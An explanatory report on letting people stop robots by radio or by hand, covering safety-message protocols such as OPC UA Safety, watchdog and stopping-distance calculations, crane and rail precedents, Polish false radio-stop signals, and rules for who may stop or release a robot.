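The hospital could install a separate network for safety messages, but somebody would have to assess every cable, switch and radio in it. The usual industrial solution, which is cheaper, follows IEC 61784-3, the standard for safety messages on industrial networks, and treats the network as a "black channel". *Industrial communication networks* (IEC, 2024) defines this as a communication system with parts that nobody has shown to meet IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics. The sender adds extra information to each message, and the receiver uses it to check the message without relying on anything in between. The hospital could therefore use its existing Wi-Fi as the black channel.

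This approach shifts the safety requirements to the devices at each end. IEC warns that putting a safety protocol into a standard device does not make it a safety device. An app on the nurse's own phone could send messages correctly for months and then freeze when she pressed "stop". The same failure could occur at the robot's end if an ordinary computer receives the message, as in the Siemens humanoid experiment.

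OPC UA Safety, from the OPC Foundation, is a protocol of this kind. Suppose a delivery robot may move only while a handset permits it:

1. The robot starts a watchdog timer and sends the handset a request containing a number, which it changes for every request.
2. The handset replies with the same number, its own identifier, its current data (such as "may move") and a check code calculated from the reply.
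3. The robot checks the number, the identifier and the code. If all three are right, it acts on the data and starts again with a new number.
4. If no acceptable reply arrives before the watchdog runs out, the robot's software replaces the handset's data with zeros.

The designers therefore have to make zero the safe value. A shared language could express both "slow down" and "stop" as a single number, the robot's maximum permitted speed. Zero would then mean "stop", and a broken link would have the same effect.

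Only the robot's clock matters here, so the two devices don't need synchronised clocks, whereas the expiring permissions in VDA 5050 do require them. But the nurse's handset can't detect communication errors or confirm that the robot has received its reply. To show "stopped" reliably, it needs a second safety connection in the opposite direction.

The robot also has to know beforehand which handset to expect. The handset's identifier can include a 128-bit number, with at least 96 random bits, so makers could give every handset a different number without keeping a central register. Somebody would still have to tell the robot which numbers to accept.

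### Which check catches which fault

IEC 61784-3 lists eight things that can go wrong with a message. The OPC Foundation matches each of them to the checks that detect it. The examples are from the hospital:

| Fault | Example | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Interference changes "stop" into "may move" | Check code |
| Loss | A reply never arrives | Changing number, watchdog |
| Unacceptable delay | A reply waits too long in a busy router | Watchdog |
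| Unintended repetition | A faulty router keeps resending an old "may move" | Changing number, watchdog |
| Incorrect sequence | An older "may move" arrives after a newer "stop" | Changing number |
| Insertion | An extra message turns up that the robot did not request | Changing number |
| Addressing | A reply meant for another machine reaches the robot | Identifier |
| Masquerade | An ordinary message looks like a safety message | Changing number, identifier, check code |

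A faulty router that repeats old messages is perhaps the most dangerous of these. After the nurse had pressed "stop", the robot would keep receiving intact messages from the right handset permitting it to move. A watchdog that only counted arrivals would not detect the fault. The changing number exposes it because an old reply contains an old number.

These checks catch accidental errors. Someone forging a message could calculate a valid check code too. The Foundation leaves security to other standards.

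PROFIsafe, an older protocol for the PROFIBUS and PROFINET industrial networks, works in much the same way. PI, the organisation behind PROFIsafe, says in *OPC UA Safety* that the newer protocol took its safety mechanisms from the older one. They differ mainly in where they are useful. PROFIsafe belongs to one family of networks, and IEC 61784-3 has separate safety protocols for about ten families. IEC's *OPC Unified Architecture* (2025), which makes OPC UA Safety an international standard, aims it at links between controllers, although the protocol's designers allowed for other uses.

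OPC UA Safety looks like the better starting point for robots from many makers. The OPC Foundation expects specialists to write additional specifications for particular uses, including robot safety and automated guided vehicles. A shared stop command could be one of these specifications. It would only have to define the data, since OPC UA Safety already specifies how to protect the message.

### How many errors may get through

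OPC UA Safety uses a 32-bit check code, so a randomly garbled message has roughly one chance in four billion of matching its code by luck. The Foundation calculated this chance for every message length it allows, and it was never above 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one in 2.5 billion. At some lengths it doesn't allow, the chance was several orders of magnitude higher, so a designer who adds fields to a message can't assume that the same code still protects it.

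As Control Design's *The Hidden Safety Network* explains, engineers commonly allow undetected communication errors 1% of a safety function's permitted failure rate. A SIL 3 function may fail dangerously at most 10⁻⁷ times an hour, so its messages may have at most 10⁻⁹ undetected errors an hour, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous running.

OPC UA Safety keeps within this share by limiting how often errors may occur. The robot discards the first faulty message and carries on. If another arrives too soon afterwards, the robot replaces the received values with zeros until somebody acknowledges the fault by hand.

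| Highest rating | Minimum time between detected errors | Undetected errors per hour | 1% of the permitted failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 2 | 6 minutes | under 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 60 minutes | under 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹ |
| SIL 4 | 600 minutes | under 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹⁰ |

For example, the SIL 3 figure is one error an hour multiplied by the 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ chance that the check code misses it. Lost messages don't count towards the limit, because the watchdog deals with them.

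IEC 62745, the 2017 standard for wireless machine controls, also sets a 1% limit but multiplies the transmitter's error rate by the number of machines receiving its signal. If one transmitter served twenty robots in the hospital, its error rate could be only one-twentieth of that allowed for a single robot.

With this much protection, the message is unlikely to be the weakest part of the stopping system. The figures cover only the link, not the handset's button, the robot's computer or its brakes.

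### Stopping on a message or on silence

A robot can stop when a "stop" message arrives or when regular "all clear" messages cease. IEC 62745 calls the first an active stop and the second a passive stop.

An active stop is quick and needs little radio traffic. But if the nurse is standing in a spot with no reception, the robot doesn't get her message and can't detect that she sent one. Repeating the message helps with occasional losses, but not where there is no signal.

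A passive stop works even where there is no signal, because the robot stops when it loses contact. A flat battery, a broken transmitter or interference also stops it. However, the robot can work only where the signal reaches, and every network fault stops it.

IEC 62745 allows a control to send a stop message and then go silent. The message usually gives the faster response because the machine doesn't have to wait for a timeout. If the message gets lost, the timeout still stops the machine. This would be a sensible design for robots too.

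In OPC UA Safety, the handset's data reaches the robot only when the robot requests it, so the robot could miss a very short press. The handset therefore has to hold "stop" for up to two watchdog periods, or until it can tell from the changing numbers that the robot has moved on to newer replies.

Third parties make the passive stop harder to use. If a delivery robot needed an "all clear" from every nurse's handset, it would stop whenever one of them lost signal in a lift. A robot on the street can't depend on an "all clear" from a firefighter it has never encountered. In the hospital, the building system could send the regular "all clear" from fixed transmitters. The nurse's handset would send "stop" to the building system, which would pass it on and withdraw the "all clear" at the same time. On the street, where no such system exists, a third party would have to rely on an active stop and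 should treat it as less certain.

### How long to wait before stopping

A robot that stops at the first missing message would make little progress, but the more missing messages it waits for before stopping, the longer it keeps moving after a real failure.

Suppose the building system sends an "all clear" every 20 milliseconds, which makes 180,000 an hour, and the network loses 1% of them at random. If each loss is independent of the others, the expected number of false stops per hour is about

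180,000 × 0.01*ᵏ*

where *k* is the number of missing messages in a row that triggers a stop. With *k* = 3, that gives 0.18 false stops an hour, or one about every five and a half hours. With *k* = 5, it gives about 0.00002 an hour, or one every six years or so. The two extra messages lengthen the wait by only 40 milliseconds, during which a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 6 cm. On these figures, there is no reason to accept the more nervous setting.

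Unfortunately, radio losses tend to come in bursts. A metal trolley blocks the signal for a while, or the robot's radio switches from one access point to the next, and several messages in a row disappear. To see how much this matters, suppose the network still loses 1% of messages overall, but after each lost message the next one has an even chance of being lost too:

| Missing messages before stopping | Wait | False stops per hour, independent losses | False stops per hour, losses in bursts |
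|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 ms | 0.18 | 225 |
| 5 | 100 ms | 0.00002 | 56 |
| 10 | 200 ms | practically none | 1.8 |
| 14 | 280 ms | practically none | 0.1 |
| 25 | 500 ms | practically none | 0.00005 |

The bursts in this example are invented and quite mild, averaging only two lost messages, yet they raise the rate of false stops from one in six years to almost one a minute. An average loss rate is therefore of little use for choosing a watchdog setting. The choice depends on how long the gaps last, measured in the building where the robots will work and with the lifts moving. No reasonable wait would cover a gap of several seconds, so the hospital would have to improve reception where such gaps occur or accept that robots will stop.

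The IEC standard's method for calculating undetected errors similarly assumed that interference changes each bit in a message independently. A 2024 amendment added a model for faults that damage several neighbouring bits at once.

Designers already set different time limits for detecting different faults. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which two small computers monitor a robot's work area through cameras and check on each other. When one computer stopped sending its regular signal, the other detected the failure after 52 milliseconds, because the researchers had set the limit at 50. They set the limit for a failed camera at two seconds to avoid false alarms. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels three metres in that time, so this setting is acceptable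 only if the second computer still has a working camera.

False stops are also a safety problem, because staff who have to restart a robot several times a day will look for a way to switch the watchdog off. The OPC Foundation regards more than one manually acknowledged fault a day as a sign that a SIL 2 or SIL 3 installation needs checking.

### The rules for wireless stop controls

IEC 62745 covers radio and infrared controls that an operator uses to run a machine. It says nothing about which frequencies or protocols to use, but it does set rules for stopping:

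- The machine must stop automatically if it receives no valid signal within a time that the control's maker declares. A risk assessment determines this time, which should not exceed half a second.
- Each safety-related stop must reach at least SIL 1 or PL c, and no single fault in the control may disable it.
- When the connection returns, the machine must not start any hazardous movement until somebody takes a deliberate action, such as releasing a button and pressing it again.
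- If people have pressed "stop" on several handsets, each handset needs its own reset.

The last rule keeps one person from cancelling another's stop, as can happen in VDA 5050. The rule on restarting would be more awkward in a hospital, where someone would have to go and restart a delivery robot that lost its signal at night. OPC UA Safety, by contrast, lets a robot resume by itself after a timeout if the designer has established that an automatic restart is safe. That seems reasonable for a slow cart that can check the floor around it with its own scanner, but not for a robot that stopped because somebody pressed a button.

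IEC 62745 also allows a "general safe stop". Like an emergency stop, it holds until somebody resets it, but it only has to work while the handset is in control of the machine. The nurse's handset can't be in contact with every passing robot at all times, so it should offer only a general safe stop. The button could then be black or red, but a red button must not have the yellow background that marks an emergency stop. The missing yellow background would be a visible sign that the button might not work.

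If several handsets with emergency stops share a machine, switching one off must stop the machine, because the person holding that handset can no longer use it to stop the machine. In the hospital, this rule would halt the robots at every change of shift, which is another reason to treat the nurse's button as a general safe stop rather than an emergency stop.

The standard covers only part of what a shared language needs. It applies to an operator's control station, so a "stop" from the building system or the floor-scrubbing robot falls outside it. A draft second edition, on which voting closed in February 2026, keeps this limit. The draft adds cybersecurity requirements and allows industrial wireless safety protocols as a way to meet the rules on data transfer. It would also require every control to have a way to prevent unauthorised use, such as a key or an access code. The 2017 edition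 required this only if the application needed it. An access code suits a crane driver's handset, but a visitor who sees a robot rolling towards a child won't know the code. Publication is planned for June 2027, and the text may still change.

### From delay to distance

The distance that a stop needs depends on the longest delay, which can be several times the usual one. With OPC UA Safety, the worst case comes about like this. The handset answers a request just before the nurse presses "stop", so its reply still says "may move". That reply reaches the robot just before the watchdog runs out. The robot sends its next request, and this time the reply gets lost. The watchdog has to run out once more, and the robot's software may take one further cycle to notice. The OPC Foundation gives the limit as

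longest delay = 2 × watchdog time + cycle time

The watchdog time must allow for a slow request, a slow reply and the processing at each end. The longest normal radio time in the Siemens humanoid experiment was 39 milliseconds. Allowing that much in each direction, plus 10 milliseconds for each device, gives 98 milliseconds, so a designer might set the watchdog to 100. With a cycle of 10 milliseconds, the longest delay would then be 210 milliseconds, more than five times the longest normal radio time. With the Siemens timeout of 192 milliseconds, the longest delay would be nearly 0.4 seconds for the link alone.

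Now suppose that a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while it drives towards her at 1.5. The total delay is 0.4 seconds, of which the link takes 0.21 and the electronics in the handset and the robot take the rest. The robot then brakes at two metres per second squared, which takes 0.75 seconds. The distance needed between them is

*S* = *v*ₚ(*t* + *v*ᵣ/*a*) + *v*ᵣ*t* + *v*ᵣ²/2*a*

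where *v*ₚ is the person's speed, *v*ᵣ the robot's speed, *t* the delay and *a* the braking. The table also shows the result for a robot that has already slowed to 0.25 metres per second:

| Part of the distance | Robot at 1.5 m/s | Robot at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks until the robot has stopped | 1.84 m | 0.84 m |
| The robot drives on during the delay | 0.60 m | 0.10 m |
| The robot brakes | 0.56 m | 0.02 m |
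| Total | 3.0 m | 0.96 m |

ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that work close to people, adds up the same parts, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 incorporates its requirements. Both also add margins, for example for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

Huang and colleagues use a simpler rule for their prototype: the closing speed times the signal delay, plus one and a half times the braking distance. For the faster robot, this gives only 2.1 metres. The rule omits the 1.2 metres that the person walks while the robot brakes, and the extra half of the braking distance makes up for less than 0.3 metres of that. The delays they measured from camera to stop signal were short, averaging 35 to 40 milliseconds with a maximum of 58, but they didn't include a radio link. The maximum comes from 10,000 cycles, and a later cycle could take longer.

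At full speed, each extra tenth of a second of delay adds 31 cm to the distance. If a wireless control took the full half second allowed by IEC 62745 instead of 0.21 seconds, the total would increase from 3.0 to 3.9 metres.

All of this assumes that the system knows about the danger from the start. A person also needs time to react, and the Japanese experiment on robot programmers allowed 1.42 seconds for this. If the nurse is kneeling by the spill and not moving, a robot approaching at 1.5 metres per second travels 3.3 metres between the moment she could first see it and the moment it stops. If it comes round a corner three metres away, her command is too late. Cutting a tenth of a second from the radio delay would shorten the robot's path by only 15 cm. If the building system has already slowed every robot in the corridor to 0.25 metres per second, the robot travels less than half a metre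 before it stops.

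## Deciding who may stop a robot

A stop command that reaches a robot in time is useless if the robot doesn't accept it. If a hospital's delivery robots accept stop commands only from registered handsets, a visitor who sees one rolling towards a toddler can't stop it from across the corridor, even if her phone could send the message. If the robots accept stop commands from anyone, a teenager in the waiting room can hold up pharmacy deliveries all afternoon. On building sites and railways, anyone has been able to give a stop command for years, so there is some evidence of how well this works.

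### The rule for cranes

The US Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires crane operators on building sites to obey a stop signal "irrespective of who gives it". The signal needs no equipment. *Standard Hand Signals*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, defines "stop" as one arm held out to the side, palm down, and swung back and forth. "Emergency stop" is the same movement with both arms.

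The section on crane signals that FindLaw reproduces allows only one person at a time to give signals such as "hoist". It exempts the stop signal from this limit and requires anyone who notices a safety problem to give it. If the crane operator and the signal person lose contact, the operator must stop any work that depends on signals.

Restarting a crane requires more than stopping one. When an operator has stopped to discuss a problem with the signal person, work resumes only once both agree that it is resolved. Under FindLaw's *Authority to stop operation*, an operator with a safety concern may refuse loads until a qualified person has determined that it is safe to continue. If the controls carry a warning sign, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the operator to leave the crane off until an authorised person removes the sign or the operator has made certain checks.

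There are good reasons to make stopping a machine easier than restarting it. A person needs to see only one danger to justify a stop, and a labourer on his first day may be the only one able to see it. Whoever restarts the machine has to know that no danger remains, which takes a wider view and usually some training. Stopping a crane needlessly wastes a few minutes, but restarting it too early can kill someone. A shared command language for robots could follow the same principle by letting anyone stop a robot but only a few people release it.

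Justice Canada's *Canada Occupational Health and Safety Regulations* (2006) are slightly narrower, requiring operators of motorised handling equipment to obey an emergency stop signal from anyone the employer has admitted to the workplace. That would include visitors on a hospital ward. The rule would give no guidance on a pavement, where no employer admits people.

Cranes also have some protection against abuse that robots would lack. The operator can see who is signalling, and a person who waves both arms to signal a stop halts only one crane and is easy to find afterwards. A radio message can come from someone out of sight and reach many robots at once.

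### False alarms on Polish railways

Polish trains brake automatically when they receive an emergency radio signal called radio-stop. The signal carries no proof of who sent it. Over the last weekend of August 2023, false signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions, according to Polskie Radio's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). The following Tuesday, false signals stopped another 25 passenger trains, delaying them by an average of seven minutes, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*.

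Some railway radios also played the Russian anthem, and a deputy interior minister suspected an attempt to destabilise the country before an election. A Polish security news site thought it was more likely a prank. Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) describes the arrest of two men, aged 24 and 29, over three false signals on the Sunday. They faced up to eight years in prison. The older man was a police officer, and Polskie Radio's *Polish police fires officer suspected of unauthorised stopping of trains* (2023) reports that his force dismissed him within days.

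The number of false alarms may not have been unusual. Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions* reports that Andrzej Bartosiewicz, who heads an association of Polish security officers, put the normal level at several hundred a year.

Ireneusz Merchel, then head of the rail operator PKP PLK, said that false signals delayed passenger trains by anything from under a minute to a dozen or so minutes and never affected safety. He added in Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK* that the system had prevented many dangerous events, but he gave no count of them and had an interest in reassuring passengers. His account of how trains restart explains the short delays. After a stop, the dispatcher and the driver speak at once, and if they find no reason for the signal, the train continues within minutes, according to Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń radio-stop zajmie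 Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok*. Because staff check the signal only after the train has stopped, checking does not delay the response to a genuine warning.

Poland's internal security agency, ABW, considers such stops more dangerous. In April 2025 it helped to catch a 57-year-old man who had been stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year. ABW's *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku* says that he risked causing a large-scale transport disaster, but doesn't explain how. The prospect of prison evidently didn't deter him, and catching him took a number of agencies several months.

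Repairing the system is even slower. Ministerstwo Infrastruktury (2025), Poland's infrastructure ministry, told parliament that PKP PLK was replacing 500 old radio sets and planned to study a signal that would be harder to imitate. The operator can't switch off the old system until a digital network replaces it. That network covered about 1,600 km of line, and a further project was to cover about 13,800 km. The ministry could give no completion date because the operator was in mediation with its contractor. Merchel had estimated that replacing the radio equipment would cost about 200 million zloty, with the train companies paying most of it.

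Piotr Combik, a colleague of Bartosiewicz, warned that trains on the digital network also brake when they lose contact, so a single attack on the network could stop far more trains than a false signal does. Any robot that stops when it loses contact has the same weakness. Verifying the sender's identity can't prevent such an attack, because the attacker doesn't have to send a valid message.

### A brake command on American trains

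Many American trains have a device at the rear that reports to the locomotive by radio and can apply the rear brakes on command. In July 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned that the devices do too little to verify who is sending the command. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025) says an attacker could stop a train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail. As of the September revision, nobody had reported such an attack to the agency.

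A forged stop message to a train can waste time and also risk brake failure, because the message operates part of the train directly. This is another reason for a shared "stop" to leave the braking to the robot's own controls.

Chris Butera of CISA told SecurityWeek (*Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*) that exploiting the weakness would require physical access to rail lines, deep knowledge and special equipment. Neil Smith, one of the two researchers CISA credits, thinks an attack would be much easier. He says the problem was first reported to the Association of American Railroads in 2005, and that the association later wanted proof from real trains, which would have been dangerous to provide. The association has disputed his claims in the past.

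About 70,000 devices now need upgrading, and work is due to begin in 2026. Smith expects this to take five to seven years and cost $7–10 billion, according to CyberInsider. That comes to at least $100,000 per device, which seems high. Even if the true cost is a tenth of his figure, it would have been far cheaper to build in a way to verify the sender before thousands of devices depended on the protocol. The first version of a robot language should therefore reserve space in each message for a signature, even if robots also accept unsigned messages.

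### Stops that trap a passenger

Anyone can already stop a driverless car without sending a message, because the car won't drive into a person standing in front of it. In January 2026, Doug Fulop and two other passengers were riding in San Francisco in a car run by Waymo, a driverless taxi company, when a man began punching its windows and threatening to kill them. The car stayed where it was. Griffith's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* reports that when the passengers called Waymo, the company said it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby. After about six minutes, cheering bystanders distracted the man, he moved away, and the car drove off.

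Waymo called the incident rare. Griffith also describes two men who stood in front of another rider's car in 2024 and harassed her. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports another attack that left a passenger in danger.

SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) asks whether the car should have tried to get away, even at the risk of hitting the attacker. The software would then have to distinguish an attacker from a frightened pedestrian banging on the window to give a warning. This seems difficult, given that the Cruise taxi in 2023 misjudged a collision with a woman directly in front of it. Some passengers prefer the cautious car anyway. When five people on e-bikes surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's Waymo in Los Angeles and tried the doors, he felt safer than he would have with a human driver, who might have panicked. He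 also valued the outside cameras, which were recording everything.

A remote stop command could make such attacks worse, because the attacker would no longer have to stand in the road. If the stop also held until an authorised person released it, Fulop's car could not have left when the man wandered off. The crane rule is based on the assumption that the machine is the danger and that stopping it makes everyone safer, which is wrong when people are inside the machine and the danger is outside.

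A ban on outside commands for cars with passengers would go too far. Elliot Slade told ABC7 (*California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026) that the Waymo he was riding in drove through the cones of a construction zone near San Francisco and then sped up. Police followed the car, and a stop command that worked from outside would have been valuable.

### What each control costs a rescuer

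A robot could limit abuse by accepting commands only from people nearby. The sender might press a button on its body, use a short-range radio link or stand in view of its camera. Signal strength alone is weak evidence of nearness, because it also depends on the transmitter's power. The time a reply takes is better evidence, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 30 cm per nanosecond. Requiring the sender to be nearby keeps one person from stopping a whole fleet, but it would not have excluded Fulop's attacker, who was very close. The requirement also excludes some rescuers, such as a guard who sees the danger on a security camera or a firefighter at the far end of a smoky corridor.

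Certificates identify the sender instead. A certificate is a digital document in which an authority, here the hospital, vouches for a handset's key. The handset signs each command with a secret key, and the robot checks the signature against the certificate. The robot can do this without a network connection if it already holds the hospital's key. However, without a connection it can't check whether the hospital has cancelled a stolen handset's certificate, so certificates should expire quickly, perhaps at the end of each shift. A nurse who stays late could then find that her handset no longer works. The visitor beside the toddler has no certificate. A certificate also doesn't prove good intentions, as the arrest of the Polish police officer suggests.

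A stop command can also expire. If an unidentified person's stop lapses after two minutes, a prank delays the robot by two minutes. But a rescuer with both hands under a trapped patient can't press the button again. A robot that is touching someone, or may have hit someone, should therefore remain stopped when the time runs out.

Any limit on stop commands should apply to the number of different robots that one sender can stop. In a fire, twenty people might press "stop" within a minute, and a cap of ten commands a minute would ignore the last ten, even though repeated commands to the same robot do no harm. Once a sender reaches the limit, other robots could respond to that person's stop commands by slowing down instead of ignoring them. The limit works only if the robots can tell senders apart, which again requires senders to have certificates or be nearby.

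Logs and penalties let anyone use the command and deal with abuse afterwards. They don't delay a rescuer who presses the button, but she may hesitate if she expects to be questioned, as in Helander and colleagues' model. Penalties should therefore apply only to deliberate false alarms. A duty to signal when they see a problem, as in the crane rule, also gives people less reason to fear blame for an honest mistake.

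### Comparing missed stops with false stops

Whether a robot should obey a doubtful command depends on the chance that it is genuine, *p*, and on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that obeying a false stop costs *F* and ignoring a genuine one costs *M* on average. If the only choices are to stop or carry on, the robot should stop when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The following figures are invented to illustrate the method. A false stop costs €20 in delay and staff time. Ignoring a genuine stop command leads to an injury one time in 50, and the average injury costs €50,000, so *M*, the expected cost of ignoring a genuine command, is €1,000. The robot should stop if the command has more than about a 2% chance of being genuine.

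Slowing down is a third choice. Suppose that slowing needlessly costs €1 and that slowing in a genuine case prevents half the expected harm, or €500. Slowing is better than carrying on if *p* is above 0.2%. Stopping prevents another €500 of harm but costs €19 more than slowing when the command is false, so it is better than slowing only if *p* is above 19/519, or 3.7%. This is the argument for slowing on weak evidence and stopping on stronger evidence.

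Now suppose that the hospital's robots receive 1,000 stop commands a year. Of these, 900 are false and come from people without registered handsets. The other 100 are genuine, but 30 of them also come from people without handsets. The last column shows what happens if ignoring a genuine stop leads to an injury only one time in 500:

| Policy | Yearly cost, injury 1 in 50 | Yearly cost, injury 1 in 500 |
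|---|---|---|
| Obey only registered handsets | €30,000 | €3,000 |
| Stop for everyone | €18,000 | €18,000 |
| Stop for registered handsets, slow for everyone else | €15,900 | €2,400 |
| Stop for everyone, with quick release cutting the cost of a false stop to €5 | €4,500 | €4,500 |

Registered handsets alone are the worst policy if the risk of injury is the higher one, because the 30 missed warnings outweigh 900 pranks, while open stopping is the worst if the risk is the lower one. The hospital is unlikely to know which risk applies, but quick release, as on Poland's railways, or slowing for strangers would work reasonably well in either case.

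The calculation leaves out two things that favour more caution about obeying stop commands. First, a command that anyone can send attracts pranksters, so the policy affects the number of false commands, and one person with a transmitter might send 900 in an afternoon. Second, some false stops cost far more than €20. If a false stop left a passenger with an attacker and cost €5,000 on average, stopping would be better than slowing only if the command was more than 90% likely to be genuine. A robot that carries people should therefore require much stronger evidence from a stranger than a linen cart does.

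### Who may lift a stop

Restricted release works only if someone authorised to release the robot is available. Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move* describes a driver who sat behind two motionless Waymos for 50 minutes before she called the police. Delays like that would soon turn people against a stop command that strangers could send.

On a crane site, the operator and the signal person must agree before work resumes. The robot's contractor and the nurse could share the decision in the same way, since the contractor can see the robot's condition and the nurse can see the floor. The contractor alone might restart the robot too soon to get the linen delivered. But if everyone who sent a stop command had to agree, a prankster could hold the robot indefinitely, so only identified senders should have a say in releasing it. The nurse's authority should come with her post,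 so that a colleague can use it after she goes home.

For a robot that carries no passengers, the rules might look like this:

| What the robot can establish | Response | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| An unsigned radio message, sender's position unknown | Slow down | It lapses after a minute unless somebody repeats it |
| An unsigned message from a person close by | Stop and call the contractor | The contractor releases the robot after checking its cameras |
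| A message signed by a registered handset | Stop | The contractor and the ward agree |
| Somebody has pressed the button on the robot | Emergency stop | A person at the robot resets it |

If the visitor near the toddler is too far away for the robot to confirm that she is nearby, the first row applies and her command only slows the robot. At 0.25 metres per second, the robot takes 12 seconds to cover three metres, so she has time to walk over and press its button.

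The contractor would also need a deadline for answering, perhaps two minutes. If nobody answers by then, ward staff should be able to release the robot at walking pace or push it aside by hand.

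## Commands from police, cities and bystanders in public places

Hardly anyone on a pavement carries a handset that a delivery robot would recognise. If a bystander sees a robot rolling towards an open cellar hatch with a man working inside, she could press a button on the robot, shout, wave, send a message to an identity that the robot broadcasts, or ring the company that runs it. A city or fire department could also send a command that applies to every robot in an area.

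These methods differ in speed and in how easily they stop the wrong robot. The times in the table are rough estimates for a robot that is five metres from the woman and moving away from her at walking pace:

| Method | Time until the robot gets the command | Likely mistake | Risk of stopping the wrong robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button on the body | about 4 seconds, if she runs | She can't find the button, or doesn't press it fully | Almost none |
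| Voice | about 1 second | The robot mishears her, or obeys a remark meant for somebody else | Every robot within earshot may respond |
| Gesture | 1–2 seconds | The robot's cameras are pointing the other way | Every robot that sees her may respond |
| Message to a broadcast identity | 10 seconds or more | She picks the wrong robot on her phone | High where similar robots are close together |
| Call to the operator | 30 seconds or more | The operator misunderstands where she is | Moderate |
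| Command to an area | seconds to several minutes | The boundary is wrong, or the robot misjudges its position | Certain, if other robots are in the area |

### A button that strangers can find

Since 1 April 2023, Japan has required a stop button on "small remote-operated vehicles", its legal category for small, slow delivery robots. According to *令和４年改正道路交通法（遠隔操作型小型車の交通方法等）の概要*, a summary from the economy ministry (METI), people must be able to work the button easily from in front of the robot and from behind it. The button must be a different colour from the surface around it so that it stands out, and pressing it must stop the motor at once.

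Other limits make the button easier to use. The robot may be at most 120 cm high, not counting sensors and cameras, so an adult can reach over it. It must also be unable to exceed 6 km/h, a brisk walking pace. If the woman runs at three metres per second, she closes the five-metre gap in just under four seconds, while the robot travels another six metres. If the robot were moving at 10 km/h, she would need more than 20 seconds. A button is therefore a useful control for strangers only on a slow robot. Someone in front of the robot can reach the button sooner, but has to stand in the robot's path.

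Before using a robot in public, the user must tell the prefecture's public safety commission the robot's model and specifications, where it will travel and where its stop button is. The police can therefore learn the button's position in advance, which would have helped the firefighters in Jersey City, who had to guess.

The Japanese rule works because it covers only one kind of machine. A walking robot would fall over if its motor stopped at once. METI's description of the button also doesn't mention brakes, so the designer would have to make sure that a cart on a slope doesn't roll.

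A company might meet the EU AI Act's requirement for a safe stop procedure with a control on its own operator's screen, which would not help the woman by the cellar. Japan's rule is more useful to her because it specifies where a person must be able to stand when pressing the button.

### Hesitating over the button

People may hesitate to press an emergency stop button even with a hand on it. *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes five three-day workshops in which dancers improvised in close contact with robot arms. The team had four professional dancers and eight researchers. One dancer guided an arm by hand while a second arm copied its movements for another dancer to respond to. Two team members kept watch, each with the emergency stop button for one of the arms.

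During a session in February 2024, a dancer crouched under the second arm, which swung down and touched the dancer's back. The button operator tensed her shoulders and held her hand over the button but didn't press it. She said afterwards that she nearly had, but she trusted the dancer's judgement. The dancer had been taking risks on purpose and described the session as one of the nicest moments with the robot.

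At the same workshop, somebody replayed the wrong recording on an arm while a dancer was leaning back on cushions beside it. This time the operator did press the button, and a video shows when:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The operator is watching the arm, with her hand over the button |
| 12 s | She shifts her gaze to follow the arm as it moves lower |
| 20 s | The dancer draws in both arms and glances at her; the person running the software stands up |
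| 27 s | The arm changes direction and moves quickly towards the dancer's legs |
| 29 s | The arm comes close to the dancer's thigh, and she presses the button |

She took about two seconds to react after the arm turned towards the dancer, although she was already watching it with her hand in place. The volunteers in the Japanese experiment on robot programmers averaged 0.53 seconds. The comparison is loose, because their robot came straight at them, whereas she had to judge a danger to somebody else. A delivery robot travelling at 6 km/h covers 3.3 metres in two seconds.

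After pressing the button, she said "sorry". She later recalled thinking "my God, I haven't pressed it properly" and worrying about spoiling a session that a dancer was enjoying.

These episodes can't show how often people hesitate. The researchers cut 60 clips from their videos, chose 13 for closer analysis and published three, and they were studying their own team. But the operators had taken part in safety briefings and had only one task. A passer-by would have neither advantage and would probably hesitate at least as long.

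If the robot answered a press at once with a light and a sound that people had learned to recognise, the woman would know that her command had worked and could attend to the man in the cellar. Making people less hesitant to press is harder. Benford and colleagues report that the team discussed whether an expert in robots or an expert in dance should hold the button. The robot expert would know what the arm might do next, while the dance expert would know whether the dancer was in trouble. Like the dance expert, a passer-by can usually see that someone is in danger without knowing anything about the robot, and that should be enough reason for her to press.

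### Shouting and waving

For about ten seconds before the operator pressed the button, people in the room showed alarm through glances, movements and noises, but nobody spoke. A robot listening only for the word "stop" would have missed these signs. Benford and colleagues suggest that robots might learn to recognise them. However, the operator also looked alarmed during the earlier session, which the dancer wanted to continue. Such signs seem reliable enough to justify slowing a robot down, but too ambiguous to justify stopping it.

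A spoken command is clearer, but a robot on a street overhears a lot of speech that isn't meant for it. Suppose, using invented figures, that it hears 2,000 remarks a day and mistakes one in 1,000 for an order to stop. It then makes two false stops a day. If somebody shouts "stop" and means it once every ten days, and the robot recognises nine out of ten such shouts, only about 4% of its stops are genuine. In the hospital example, stopping was better than slowing down when the chance that a command was genuine was above 3.7%, so stopping is slightly better here too. If the robot overheard twice as many remarks, it should slow down instead.

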